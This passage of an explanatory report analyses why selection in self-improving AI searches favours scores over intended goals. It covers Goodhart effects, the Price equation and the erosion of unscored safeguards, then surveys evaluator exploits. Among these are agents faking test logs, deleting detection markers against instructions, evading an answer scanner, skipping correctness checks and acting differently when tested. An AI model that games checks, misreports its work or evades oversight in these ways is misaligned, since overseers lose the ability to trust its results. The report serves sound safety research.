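The inner loop is an evolutionary search that keeps only one workflow at a time. A workflow is a written plan that divides a task among copies of the model. For a finance task, one copy might clean the data, another design a trading rule and a third test it. The plan sets the order in which the copies work and what each must report. The model runs a new plan, compares the result with the best so far, and keeps the new plan if it judges the new result better. The model's comments then guide the next proposal.

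The outer loop changes the model's weights. The model carries out the best plan for each task 18 times and ranks the results. Lee and colleagues then train it on the 15 runs it ranked highest, with the plan removed from the training prompt so that the model has to learn to organise the work without being given one. The model handed work to another copy of itself in 1 of 110 runs before training and in 87 after two cycles. The retrained model then takes over all three roles.

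For the final assessment, Lee and colleagues used two stronger models from other developers as judges, neither of which had been used in the loop. On three test tasks, these judges preferred the new model's work to the original's in 53.9% of decided comparisons after one cycle and 69.9% after two. The model also became a better judge without any training in judging. Its agreement with the outside judges rose from 73% to 91% after one cycle and 93% after two. When the original model carried out both its own plans and those of the model trained for one cycle, the trained model's plans won 64% of comparisons, which suggests that it had also become a better planner.

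On public benchmarks, the score rose from 28.8% to 31.7% on a set of scientific data tasks and fell from 37.3% to 35.2% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The fall could be due to chance. Three test tasks and two cycles are too few to show whether the loop would keep working as intended over more cycles.

Lee and colleagues warn that a model judging its own work can reinforce errors, because the worker and the judge share learned assumptions. Dividing the work among copies adds different roles and viewpoints, but any false belief in the weights is present in every copy. MASS also has no equivalent of the Red Queen system's promotion test, so the retrained model becomes the judge even if its judgement has got worse.

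*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends a separate judge for reporting results, since a system trained against one judge is likely to exploit that judge's biases. Lee and colleagues used outside judges in this way, so their measured gains are more credible than the model's own verdicts would be. These judges could have revealed drift after a cycle finished, but they could not stop the loop from training on it.

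## Why selection favours the score over the designer's intention

Coding benchmarks, automated reviewers and models that judge their own work all measure the intended goal imperfectly. A variant's fitness F is therefore its intended value V, meaning how well it achieves that goal, plus an error X:

F = V + X

The error in a variant's score can come from luck, such as an easy set of test questions, or from something that the evaluator wrongly rewards or fails to penalise. Selection acts only on the sum of intended value and error, so it favours variants with large positive errors as well as variants with high intended value.

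### The best of 100 variants

Suppose that V and X are independent and that each follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Fitness then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant scores about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. The proportion of this that is intended value equals V's share of the variance:

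Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) = 1 / (1 + 1) = 1/2

The winner is therefore only about 1.77 better than average in intended value, and the other 1.77 is error. The same calculation for other numbers of variants gives these averages:

| Variants tried | Winner's score | Winner's intended value | Highest intended value available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
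| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Selection still helps here, and trying more variants helps further. But the score overstates the improvement, and the overstatement grows with the number of variants tried.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this overstatement in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better. With 16 test questions, reused in every round, the final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 test questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. When a newer model started from an instruction that was already good, scores on 16 test questions rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

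These errors come mostly from luck, and a larger test reduces them. But when Hu and Tang ran the prompt optimiser GEPA, its real gains were no greater with 256 questions than with 16, although its reported gains were much more accurate. Adding questions also does not correct an evaluator that consistently rewards the wrong thing.

### Goodhart's law and very large errors

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens:

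- **Regressional.** Selecting for a high score also selects for error, as in the calculation above. No inexact measure avoids this.
- **Extremal.** Selection leads to unusual cases in which the score no longer tracks the goal. A wind gauge, for example, may give false readings in winds stronger than it was built for.
- **Causal.** The score and the goal go together, but raising one does not raise the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of long answers that tend to be good because they are informative. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better.
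- **Adversarial.** Another agent with different goals manipulates the measure.

If the regressional effect is the only problem, the winner is still better than average. The outcome can be much worse if errors have a heavy tail, meaning extreme values are far more common than in a normal distribution.

If the intended value and the error are both normally distributed, a score of 10 most likely consists of an intended value near 5 and an error near 5. Suppose instead that the intended value is normally distributed but the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for any x above 1. One variant in 1,000 then has an error above 10, while only about one in 3.5 million has an intended value above 5. Nearly all the variants that score above 10 therefore have ordinary intended values and very large errors. Their intended value averages about 0.3 and falls towards 0 as the required score rises.

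*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result. It assumes that intended value and error are independent, that the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, and that selection keeps everything that scores above a threshold. As the threshold rises without limit, the average intended value returns to what it was before selection. If the error's tail is light enough and intended value has no upper limit, the average rises without limit instead. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) reports a case in which stronger selection first raised the average intended value and then lowered it. In that case, intended value was limited to between 0 and 1 and the error had a heavy tail.

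A single scoring bug can produce the same pattern in a small search. Suppose that, in the normal case, one variant in 1,000 triggers a bug that adds 10 points to its score but nothing to its intended value. The winner's intended value then averages 1.08 with 10 variants and 1.61 with 100, but only 0.97 with 1,000, because a search of that size usually includes a variant that triggers the bug.

All these calculations assume that error is independent of intended value, which is often false. A coding agent that skips its safety checks, for instance, may be worse and score higher for the same reason. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. When both parts are normal, intended value is on average this fraction of a high score:

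(Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2Cov(V, X))

The covariance, Cov(V, X), is positive if variants with a high value tend to have large errors and negative if they tend to have small ones. With variances of 1 and 4 and a covariance of −1.5, the fraction is −0.5/2, or −1/4. Fitness still has a variance of 2, so the best of 100 variants still scores 3.55 above average. But even without a heavy tail, its intended value is now 0.89 below average.

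Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case with dependent, heavy-tailed errors in which a lighter tail makes the intended value fall faster, so the rule that heavier tails are worse assumes independence. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, the error has its heaviest tail among the worst variants, and the intended value can fall without limit.

Researchers don't yet know how heavy the tails are in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are models trained to score text as people would, and found that the models' scores were consistent with light tails. Test suites have a maximum score, so their errors can't be arbitrarily large. But if variants that do the task as intended rarely get full marks and an exploit always does, exploits will still get most of the top scores.

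### The Price equation

The calculations so far cover a single round of selection. An equation that George Price published in 1970 describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + avg(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is the trait, such as the length of a prompt or whether an agent keeps a log, and z̄ is its average. A variant's fitness, w, is proportional to the number of offspring it leaves, and w̄ is the average fitness. Δz is the average difference between a parent's trait and its offspring's. The first term is the effect of selection, which raises the average of any trait that is positively correlated with fitness. The second is the effect of imperfect inheritance, such as mutations that damage the trait.

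If the trait is fitness itself, the first term becomes Var(w)/w̄, which is never negative, so selection alone never lowers the average score. If the trait is intended value, the first term is Cov(w, V)/w̄, which can be positive or negative. The score can therefore rise while intended value falls, as in the example that ended at −0.89.

A trait can also covary with fitness, and so spread, without improving the score. Suppose there are ten agents, of which two have a better editing tool and a fitness of 2, while the other eight have a fitness of 1. Those two and one of the others keep no log of their work, so 30% of the agents lack a log. The average fitness is 1.2 and the covariance between fitness and lacking a log is 0.14, so the share without a log rises by 0.14/1.2, to about 42%. Lacking a log did not improve the score, but it spread because both agents with the better editing tool happened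 to lack one. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) points out that the covariance implies nothing about cause, since the trait may raise fitness, fitness may raise the trait, or something else may raise both.

Engineers can use the equation to diagnose their own searches. *Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization* (2013) uses it to separate the contribution of selection from that of mutation and crossover. But the equation covers only one generation at a time, so a longer forecast needs assumptions about how the covariance will change.

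### How fast an exploit spreads

For a trait that a variant either has or lacks, z is 1 or 0 and its average is the share p of the population that has it. *The Price equation program* (2018) shows that if offspring always inherit the trait, the covariance term gives the whole change in p. Suppose that 1% of a population carries an exploit that doubles fitness. The carriers have a fitness of 2 and the others 1, so

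Δp = p(1 − p) / (1 + p)

The ratio of carriers to non-carriers doubles every generation, from 1:99 to 2:99, then 4:99. After seven generations it is 128:99, and the carriers are in the majority.

| Generation | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with the exploit | 1.0% | 3.9% | 13.9% | 39.3% | 56.4% | 91.2% |

If the exploit raised fitness by only 10%, it would take 49 generations to reach a majority. In a search that always breeds from the highest scorer, it would take only one generation. A single carrier among 100 variants may leave no offspring by chance. Even if the carrier is twice as fit as the others, its lineage dies out about one time in five. But a language model that has written an exploit once may well write it again, so an early loss often only delays the spread.

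Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, proves a related result for AI systems that design their own descendants. A system's fitness is the amount of computing power people allocate to it. A group of systems that keeps a higher long-run growth rate than all the others eventually makes up nearly the whole population, however small the difference. Long-run success depends on the growth of the whole line of descendants, so an exploit that doubles a variant's score but stops its descendants from improving can spread at first and still disappear.

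### How an unscored property disappears

A property that the evaluator ignores can disappear without any exploit. Suppose that each new generation has a 2% chance of breaking an agent's habit of asking before it deletes files, and that nothing repairs it. The share of lineages that still have the habit after 50 generations is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

Half of the lineages have lost the habit after about 34 generations, and 87% have lost it after 100. This loss appears entirely in the second term of the Price equation. If later edits restored the habit in 1% of the lineages without it each generation, the share of lineages with the habit would settle at about a third.

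The property disappears faster when it reduces fitness, because variants that lose it leave more offspring. The next table uses the same 2% chance of breakage and adds a small effect on fitness.

| Effect of the property on fitness | Share that still has it after 50 generations |
|---|---|
| Lowers fitness by 10% | 1% |
| Lowers fitness by 5% | 9% |
| None | 36% |
| Raises fitness by 5% | 64% |

In the last row, selection roughly offsets the breakage and the share eventually settles at 58%, so even a small reward for the property can keep it common.

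Liu and Long (2026), in *Masked Erosion*, showed that agents can lose safeguards through chance or selection. They deleted written safeguards from agents' harnesses one at a time and used a comparison of test scores to decide whether each deletion stayed. When a safeguard barely lowered the score, chance decided the outcome, and a strict statistical test blocked most deletions. When a safeguard lowered the number of tasks solved, deleting it really did raise the score, so the same test allowed the deletion. In one experiment, asking an owner for permission reduced the agent's task success by 15 percentage points. All six harnesses kept this safeguard when each comparison used 20 tasks, but all six lost it when each used 40, because the larger test could detect the gain from removing it. Larger tests reduce the role of chance, but they also select more reliably against an unscored property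 that lowers the score.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) goes further and states that safety measures reduce fitness and that evolution removes whatever reduces fitness. This is too general, because a check that prevents failed tasks can raise fitness, and many safeguards do not measurably lower it. The 2% rate is also only an illustration. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) finds that existing studies have not established how often self-improving systems lose safety properties when nobody is attacking them. Measuring this requires applying a fixed set of safety tests to systems as they undergo ordinary, harmless updates. The few measurements so far, including some that show models refusing fewer harmful requests, come from particular experiments.

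### Where the argument fails

If the evaluator is exact, there is no error to select for. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a single number can rank candidates perfectly for a particular task. A program that measures the radius of packed circles does this, and so does a proof checker, provided that the designers stated the right theorem and the software has no bugs. But an evaluator is exact only about what it measures. A proof checker can verify a proof exactly without detecting whether the agent deleted someone's files while writing it.

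Selection also can't favour an exploit that the search never produces. In Harris's model, fitness need not rise, since a program may design worse descendants. Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable value if it has an upper limit and every program has some minimum chance of leaving a copy that only ever copies itself. No chain of edits can reach a variant that rewrites the scoring code if that code is outside the editable scope and the agent has no other access to it. But a better language model can reach more exploits with the same editable scope, and copies that preserve progress also preserve exploits.

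Keeping a population varied slows the spread of an exploit. If a search has ten islands of equal size that never exchange variants, an exploit that arises on one of them can take over at most a tenth of the population. An archive may also contain earlier variants with a property that later ones have lost. This protection is weak if the developers pick the highest-scoring variant at the end, because a single variant that uses the exploit can then be the one they choose. Diversity methods also usually sort variants by traits such as program length, and the same exploit can work in both short and long programs.

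Stopping early can help because the first improvements in a score often reflect real progress towards what the designer intended. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a version of this, which it calls Goldilocks' law. Under its assumptions, an agent with limited enough capabilities improves on the present situation by pursuing a suitable imperfect objective, but a sufficiently capable agent that pursues an imperfect objective causes a catastrophe.

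It is hard to know when to stop selecting for higher scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit for heavy-tailed errors. If the score and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, keeping less than about the top half of candidates may already be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995. These figures are far too strict for normally distributed errors, where picking the best of 100 still helps at a correlation of 0.71. Developers can't tell from the score which case applies, because it keeps rising in both. They need a separate measure of intended value, such as a held-out test that covers what the score leaves out.

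### Why no intention to cheat is needed

The Price equation has terms for fitness, traits and inheritance, but none for a variant's goals or understanding. An evaluator that gives full marks for stored answers will do so whether they came from a random edit, a misunderstanding or a deliberate plan. Only one of Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms, the adversarial one, involves an agent with its own goals. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier research that the gap between score and quality is a property of the measure and widens as optimisation gets stronger, whatever the optimiser intends.

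Intention can still affect which variants arise. A language model trying to exploit a weak test may produce an exploit sooner and more often than random changes would, but once the exploit exists, it spreads at the same rate as an accidental one with the same score.

The same reasoning applies to deception. Harris considers a case where people's ratings determine fitness, and a system's rating is the sum of its real capability and its ability to make evaluators overrate it. If the two vary independently and the conditions for fitness to approach its maximum hold, selection drives both to their highest reachable values. The systems need not know they are misleading anyone, since an inherited habit of sounding confident would be enough if evaluators rewarded it. Harris suggests basing fitness on automatic measurements instead. This would remove the reward for misleading people, but other kinds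 of reward hacking would still be possible.

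## How evolved systems have exploited their evaluators

An exploit can spread as soon as one variant scores higher than it should and the search keeps it. Researchers have recorded such cases since the early 1980s, in systems ranging from simulated animals to language-model agents. Many of the exploits relied on something the score didn't measure, and others on errors in the software that ran the test. A few interfered with the checks or with the record of which variant had earned credit.

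### Flaws in the measure

Karl Sims, who published a well-known study of evolved virtual creatures in 1994, tried to evolve creatures made of jointed blocks that could walk. Each creature's fitness was its average ground speed over a life of ten simulated seconds. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' first-hand accounts, the creatures instead became tall and rigid and fell over, and some added a somersault to travel further. When a tower 10 metres high topples, its centre moves about 5 metres sideways, which averages about 0.5 metres per second over the ten seconds, and a taller one scores higher. Sims removed the exploit by letting each creature settle before the measurement began.

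Correcting a flawed measure can introduce a new flaw. Krcah, who built on Sims's work, bred creatures to jump and scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Typical creatures jumped about 7 centimetres, but some were motionless towers whose centre of gravity was high from the start. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had begun closest to the ground. Some scores rose almost tenfold, and Krcah saw why only by watching the creatures. The high scorers had a heavy head on a long thin pole, and as they fell head first, the foot of the pole swung into the air.

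In other cases, every expert took a requirement for granted, so nobody wrote it down. An evolved lens system performed twice as well as two earlier designs that had seemed close to the best possible, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

Some evaluators have given full marks because they found no error. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving it, selects variants by the number of tests they pass. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a broken sorting program, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another project, a limit on processor time led to programs that slept forever, since a sleeping program uses almost none.

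A third GenProg experiment scored programs on how closely their output matched correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many variants with perfect scores appeared at once. The experimenters read the programs and found them still broken. One variant had deleted the answer files when it ran, and the evaluator gave a perfect score whenever it had no file to compare with. The other variants therefore got perfect scores too, so the scores no longer gave a basis for selection. In all three cases, researchers rewrote the fitness function or prohibited certain actions, and the search then produced real repairs.

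A similar mistake occurred in safety research by Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026). *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* develops probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read the internal activity of Google's Gemini model as it processes a message, and they take little compute. The team used AlphaEvolve, the agent that evolves programs with a language model, to design probes and to automate the search for attacks that get past defences. One search crashed servers because its evaluator counted a missing answer as a success. That score is the same whether the system has found nothing wrong or has stopped running. An evaluator can avoid this problem by treating a missing answer as an invalid test and giving it no score.

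### Approximate checks in mathematics

Evolved systems can exploit evaluators even in mathematics, where the goal is exact, because a computer often has to check an approximation to it. Suppose a function must be positive everywhere between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) − 0.5 equals 0.5 at every tested point and −1.5 halfway between them, so it passes. Georgiev and colleagues encountered this kind of loophole while working with AlphaEvolve and called it a "cheating phenomenon". It also occurred when an evaluator relied on answers from a cheap and unreliable language model.

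Their fullest example concerns graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. A graph's edge density is roughly the share of pairs of points that are joined. Its triangle density is the share of triples in which all three points are joined to each other. The goal was to find the lowest possible triangle density for every edge density. The known answer is a curve made up of arcs that bulge upwards. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 graphs, and the evaluator plotted each one by its two densities and joined neighbouring points on the plot with straight lines. The score was the area under those lines, which the search tried to minimise.

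The lowest possible triangle density is 0 at an edge density of 1/2 and 2/9 at an edge density of 2/3. Halfway along the straight line between these two points, the triangle density is 1/9, or about 0.111. The true minimum there is about 0.119, so the line passes below what any graph can achieve. AlphaEvolve arranged its graphs so that the lines between them cut off as much of the true curve's bulge as possible.

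Georgiev and colleagues realised their mistake when the area came out smaller than the known optimum. They replaced the connecting lines with two lines from each point, a horizontal one to the left and one with a slope of 3 to the right. Known theorems guarantee that these never pass below the true curve. In the two-point example, the estimate at the midpoint becomes 2/9, which is too high, but the search can lower it only by supplying more real graphs. With the new score, the search converged on the correct curve. On an open problem, with no known optimum for comparison, the team could have mistaken an impossibly good score for a discovery.

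Another AlphaEvolve search looked for a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The mathematician Terence Tao, who worked on the project, recalls in the 2025 blog post *math discovery at scale* that the first evaluator accepted distances that were only approximately equal. Crowding several corners together satisfies such a test, because any other corner is then almost equally far from each of them. Tao describes the system as "extremely good at locating" exploits in the team's checking code. The team changed the score to divide each corner's error by the square of the polygon's shortest side, so that halving that side quadruples the penalty for the same error. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every corner had three others at equal distance, but none with four.

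For some problems, the team blocked a possible exploit in advance. One task was to arrange infinitely long cylinders so that each touched all the others. Rounding errors can make nearly parallel cylinders seem to touch, so the evaluator accepted only contacts inside a box 100 units wide. For another problem, the team compared a fast evaluator that used ordinary rounded arithmetic, which they describe as leaky, with a slower but more reliable one that used exact fractions.

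*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that AlphaEvolve's programs sometimes raised their scores by returning an unexpected type of value. In Python, for instance, the special value "not a number" is never greater than anything, so an evaluator that rejects errors greater than 0.001 would accept it. The team that studied AlphaEvolve's users responded by adding a trial stage, in which users look at a candidate's scores and pictures before starting a long search. A second model also scans the set-up for known weaknesses.

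### Selection on noise

If scores vary by chance, a search can also select for luck. Kramár and colleagues met this problem when they used AlphaEvolve to design probes. Each probe starts training from random weights, and probes of the same design performed very differently depending on those weights. When the researchers kept the trained probe itself, choosing the luckiest start was useful, because the probes that did best on the selection data also did better on separate test data. But AlphaEvolve evolves the code for the probe's design, which doesn't include the starting weights, so the next training run doesn't inherit a lucky start.

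The search can therefore pick a design that scored well only by luck, which brings no lasting improvement. In the real search, AlphaEvolve started from an existing design and selected new ones using a weighted mixture of missed attacks and false alarms. Not all of its progress was luck. Kramár and colleagues estimate a probability above 95% that one of the evolved designs is better than the other probes they compared it with.

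Noise can hide losses as well as create false gains. In *Evo-Bench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to improve the harness around another model, and examined some of the runs round by round. One of the nine, Qwen3.6-27B, had the same code scored in three rounds, with results that differed by up to 2.2 points. It later made changes that left the score 4.3 points below its best, attributed most of the fall to noise, and submitted the worse version. Part of the fall probably was noise, since its best score was the highest of the three for the same code. But even the lowest of those three scores was about 2 points above the score of the version it submitted.

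### Flaws in the test environment

Many searches test their variants in a simulation, where an error in the simulated physics can be worth more than skill. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* includes these cases:

| Intended behaviour | Flaw in the simulator | What evolved | What the developers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming | Errors in calculating motion built up at high speed | Creatures that twitched small body parts and shot through the water | Sims corrected the simulator |
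| Jumping | A certain contact between two corners of the same body triggered an upward push | Creatures that knocked their own parts together and flew into the air | Sims corrected the simulator |
| Crawling, by soft robots | The simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells | Tiny bodies that sank into the ground between steps and gained energy when the simulator pushed them out | The team set a larger minimum size, damped contact with the ground and adjusted the time steps |
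| Walking around walls, in the video game *NERO* | The game engine had a little-known bug | Robots that wiggled their way up vertical walls | The game's developers closed the loophole |

In 1997 Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The aim was a fast stop with little stress on the aircraft and pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. Feldt found no fault in the search program and then examined the simulator. The evolved software was applying a force so large that the computer could not store the number, which rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress. Feldt later proposed evolutionary search as a way to find bugs in software, an early contribution to a new branch of software engineering.

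After someone repairs one error in an evaluator, the search can find another. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and had a well-tested model for calculating the energy. The search placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model, but the next run's solution broke a different law of physics, and they then ended the collaboration.

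A university team in Freiburg used an evolution strategy to train a network to play the Atari game Q\*bert, scoring it by the points it earned in the game. The network found a sequence of moves after which the first level never ended and points kept accumulating, which raised the record from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The bug had gone unnoticed through decades of play. Developers of the original game said they had not known of it, although they had worked on a different version. The network's behaviour is an exploit if the researchers wanted it to play the levels well, but not if they wanted as many points as possible.

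Test data can also contain a shortcut. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted networks that learn during their lifetime which items are safe to eat. They changed the safe items in each generation so a network could not inherit the answers. High-scoring networks evolved with almost no connections, and most did not even use the sight of the food. The researchers found they had always alternated safe and poisonous items, so a network could succeed by doing the opposite of what its last reward indicated. Putting the items in random order solved the problem.

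Language-model systems have exploited flaws in test software too. In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which evolved kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on Nvidia's chips. The kernels were meant to give the same results as the originals but run faster, and Sakana reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Outside readers ran the published code and found that some of the gains were not real, which Sakana's own checks had missed before publication. In its correction, the company said the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, as well as other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana strengthened the evaluation code and said it would revise its paper.

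Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, used OpenEvolve to search for a rule for discarding most of a language model's cache without losing accuracy. The cache stores information about every token the model has read, and with long texts it can take up as much memory as the weights. Programs were scored on RULER, a benchmark that tests how well a model uses long texts. Each program was supposed to rank the tokens and return only as many as the memory budget allowed.

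One mutation removed the few characters of code that cut the list down to the budget. The resulting program discarded nothing and scored highly because the model could still use the whole cache. Poudel and colleagues added conditions that the evaluator checks before scoring a program. A program that chooses individual tokens must return exactly the permitted number, with no repeats and no positions outside the text. If it doesn't, the evaluator marks the output as invalid rather than giving it a low score, which would still compare the program with others that had done the task.

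Poudel and colleagues' search also produced rules that did poorly under heavier compression, because it tested them only under light compression. None of the programs had cheated. The first four versions evolved with only 12% of the cache discarded, and the score at that setting climbed to 85.5. But the fourth version was roughly 20 points behind existing methods with 25% discarded, and 40 points behind with 83% discarded. The researchers then moved the search to 83% and gave the programs different information about each token. The new starting program scored about 91.2 before any evolution, and evolution added 0.2, so nearly all the improvement came from people restating the problem.

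### Interference with checks or credit

Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, a program of the late 1970s and early 1980s, invented and revised its own heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its work. It gave each rule a numerical worth, which rose when the rule contributed to valuable discoveries. In a 1983 paper, Lenat described a new rule whose worth quickly rose almost to the maximum. At first he couldn't see why. Close monitoring showed that whenever another rule made a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers.

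The rule had found nothing, but the record credited it with a discovery, and Eurisko used the record to decide which rules to rely on. Lenat found this kind of exploit hard to prevent because the rules could alter any safeguard written into the program. He eventually moved the assignment of credit into a small core of protected code that the rules could not change.

A check that variants cannot alter can still fail if they behave differently during the test. Ofria studied small programs that copied themselves, and wanted to stop their copying speed from improving because this could obscure the effects of another trait. After each mutation, the system tested the mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when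 they received those inputs, so they passed the test and copied faster outside it.

Ofria next gave the test random inputs like those in the normal environment. This helped, but some programs evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that skipped them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and those that passed could then outpace their ancestors. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each lineage in the normal environment and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors. These programs were short lists of instructions and could not represent the idea of being tested.

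The Darwin Gödel Machine, which evolves coding agents by having them edit their own code, produced two kinds of false report. The first concerned unit tests, small checks on individual parts of a program, which the agents were supposed to run before submitting a repair. Sakana AI found that an agent had sometimes written a log showing that the tests had passed when it had never run them. The log then became part of the text the agent was working from, so the agent went on as if its changes were correct.

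Sakana classifies this as reward hacking, but a false log would not by itself have raised the agent's benchmark score, because the benchmark runs its own hidden tests on the finished repair. The log mainly misled the agent, and it would also mislead any person or model that relied on the agent's account of its work.

The second case was a clearer exploit. The researchers wrote a new score that measured how often an agent pretended to use a tool, and asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to improve it. The score relied on markers that showed when a tool had run. Many of the resulting changes did reduce the false reports. But in some cases the agent removed the markers, although it had been explicitly instructed not to, and one such variant got a perfect score because the detector had nothing left to detect. The researchers noticed because the system records every change in a variant's lineage. Sakana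 says that this case was easy to detect and that preventing such attempts needs more work. As with Eurisko's list of discoverers, the variants being scored could alter the evidence behind the score.

Evo-Bench was designed with such behaviour in mind. Each of its nine models had up to 20 rounds, 1,000 steps and 48 hours to improve a simple harness for a fixed model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. To diagnose failures, it could read the complete records of 160 practice tasks, including the expected answers. The final score came from 448 held-out tasks. Huang and colleagues describe three forms of cheating that this freedom made possible, and a control for each:

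- A model could copy practice answers into the harness or tamper with the scoring. The harness therefore ran in a separate sandbox on tasks from which the researchers had removed the answers, and the scoring code stayed outside both sandboxes.
- The harness could look up benchmark answers on the web. Some tasks required web searches, so the researchers could not switch off access. A scanner instead checked what came back for known answer keys and similar material, and any confirmed match reduced the score for that attempt to zero.
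- A model could disguise what it had retrieved so that the scanner would miss it. To find this, Huang and colleagues had OpenAI's Codex review the full record of every run.

The review found that one of the nine models, MiniMax M3, had evaded the scanner. Huang and colleagues set the affected attempts to zero and recalculated its results. Its harness still scored 41.4, against 29.7 for the starting harness, so the model had made real improvements as well as cheating. It would have been impossible to tell from the uncorrected score alone how much came from each.

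### Blind mutation and language models

Many of these exploits, including some of the most elaborate, came from random mutation. It produced programs that behaved differently when they were being tested, and a program that deleted the answer files. A search can therefore get around a check without a language model or any model of its evaluator.

Language models can, however, reach exploits that random changes almost never would. Random mutation works best when an exploit is very simple or when each small step towards it raises the score. A slightly taller creature falls slightly further, so selection can build a tower gradually. But a fake test log is useless until it looks real, and random letters would practically never produce one that does. A language model can write a convincing fake at the first attempt. Removing the Darwin Gödel Machine's markers also took a precise edit to a particular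 part of the code, and the instruction to leave the markers alone had revealed their existence to the model.

Some exploits in language-model searches need no such knowledge. In the cache study, the mutation deleted a few characters, which a random edit could also have done, and the deletion may have been accidental. The exploits in mathematics are harder to classify because AlphaEvolve mostly evolved programs that ran their own numerical searches. The language model may have written an ordinary optimiser, which then found the gap in the evaluator by trial and error.

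Developers can tell a language model which shortcuts are off limits, which they can't do with a random number generator. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, such instructions were not enough to prevent the shortcuts. Language models also leave more evidence than a blind search, which leaves only the code before and after each change. The Evo-Bench review depended on this extra evidence, such as messages, tool calls and stated reasons. But a model's own account can be false, as happened with the test logs.

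None of these studies ran a blind search and a language-model search against the same flawed evaluator. The cases show that both can find exploits, but not which finds them more often for a given number of variants or amount of computation. The result would also depend on the flaw. Random changes to numbers might find a rounding error first, while a language model would have a large advantage when the exploit consists of plausible text.

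### How often exploits occur

Case reports show that something can happen, but they seldom record how many searches ran without it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* presents 27 anecdotes, which researchers contributed because the results had surprised them. Some describe legitimate solutions that were better than expected. According to the paper, digital evolution probably surprises researchers most often when they select for something other than what they intended. This is the judgement of experienced practitioners, and the paper proposes a survey to measure how common surprises are.

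Exploits are also likely to be under-reported. According to the collection, papers conventionally describe only the final, successful experiment and leave out the failures that led up to it. Researchers also have to notice an exploit before they can report it. In most of the cases here, either the score was too good to believe, such as one below the mathematical minimum, or the behaviour looked absurd. An exploit that raised an agent's success rate from 41% to 44% would look like ordinary progress.

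The larger studies of AlphaEvolve report reward hacking but not how often it occurs. Georgiev and colleagues tried 67 problems and describe cheating in several, but don't count the affected runs. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* covers more than 2,300 experiments, which 11 mathematicians ran over three months, and describes reward hacking as a regular problem that users have to diagnose. Sakana AI says the Darwin Gödel Machine found real remedies for false reports of tool use in "many instances", and in "some cases" removed the markers used to detect them.

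Evo-Bench comes closest to providing a rate of cheating, with one model in nine evading the scanner. Each model had only one main run, so the figure is weak evidence about any particular model. A model that evades the scanner in a third of its runs would appear clean in a single run two times out of three. The figure also covers only one of the three forms of cheating, and only the cases that the Codex review caught. Two of the seven programs that Bhan and colleagues examined used stored answers, but this count is also small, and top-ranked programs are not a fair sample of all the programs a search produces.

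Even a reliable rate would need a clear unit. Suppose that one variant in 1,000 contains an exploit and that each variant is independent of the others. The chance that a search produces at least one is then

1 − 0.999ᴺ

where N is the number of variants.

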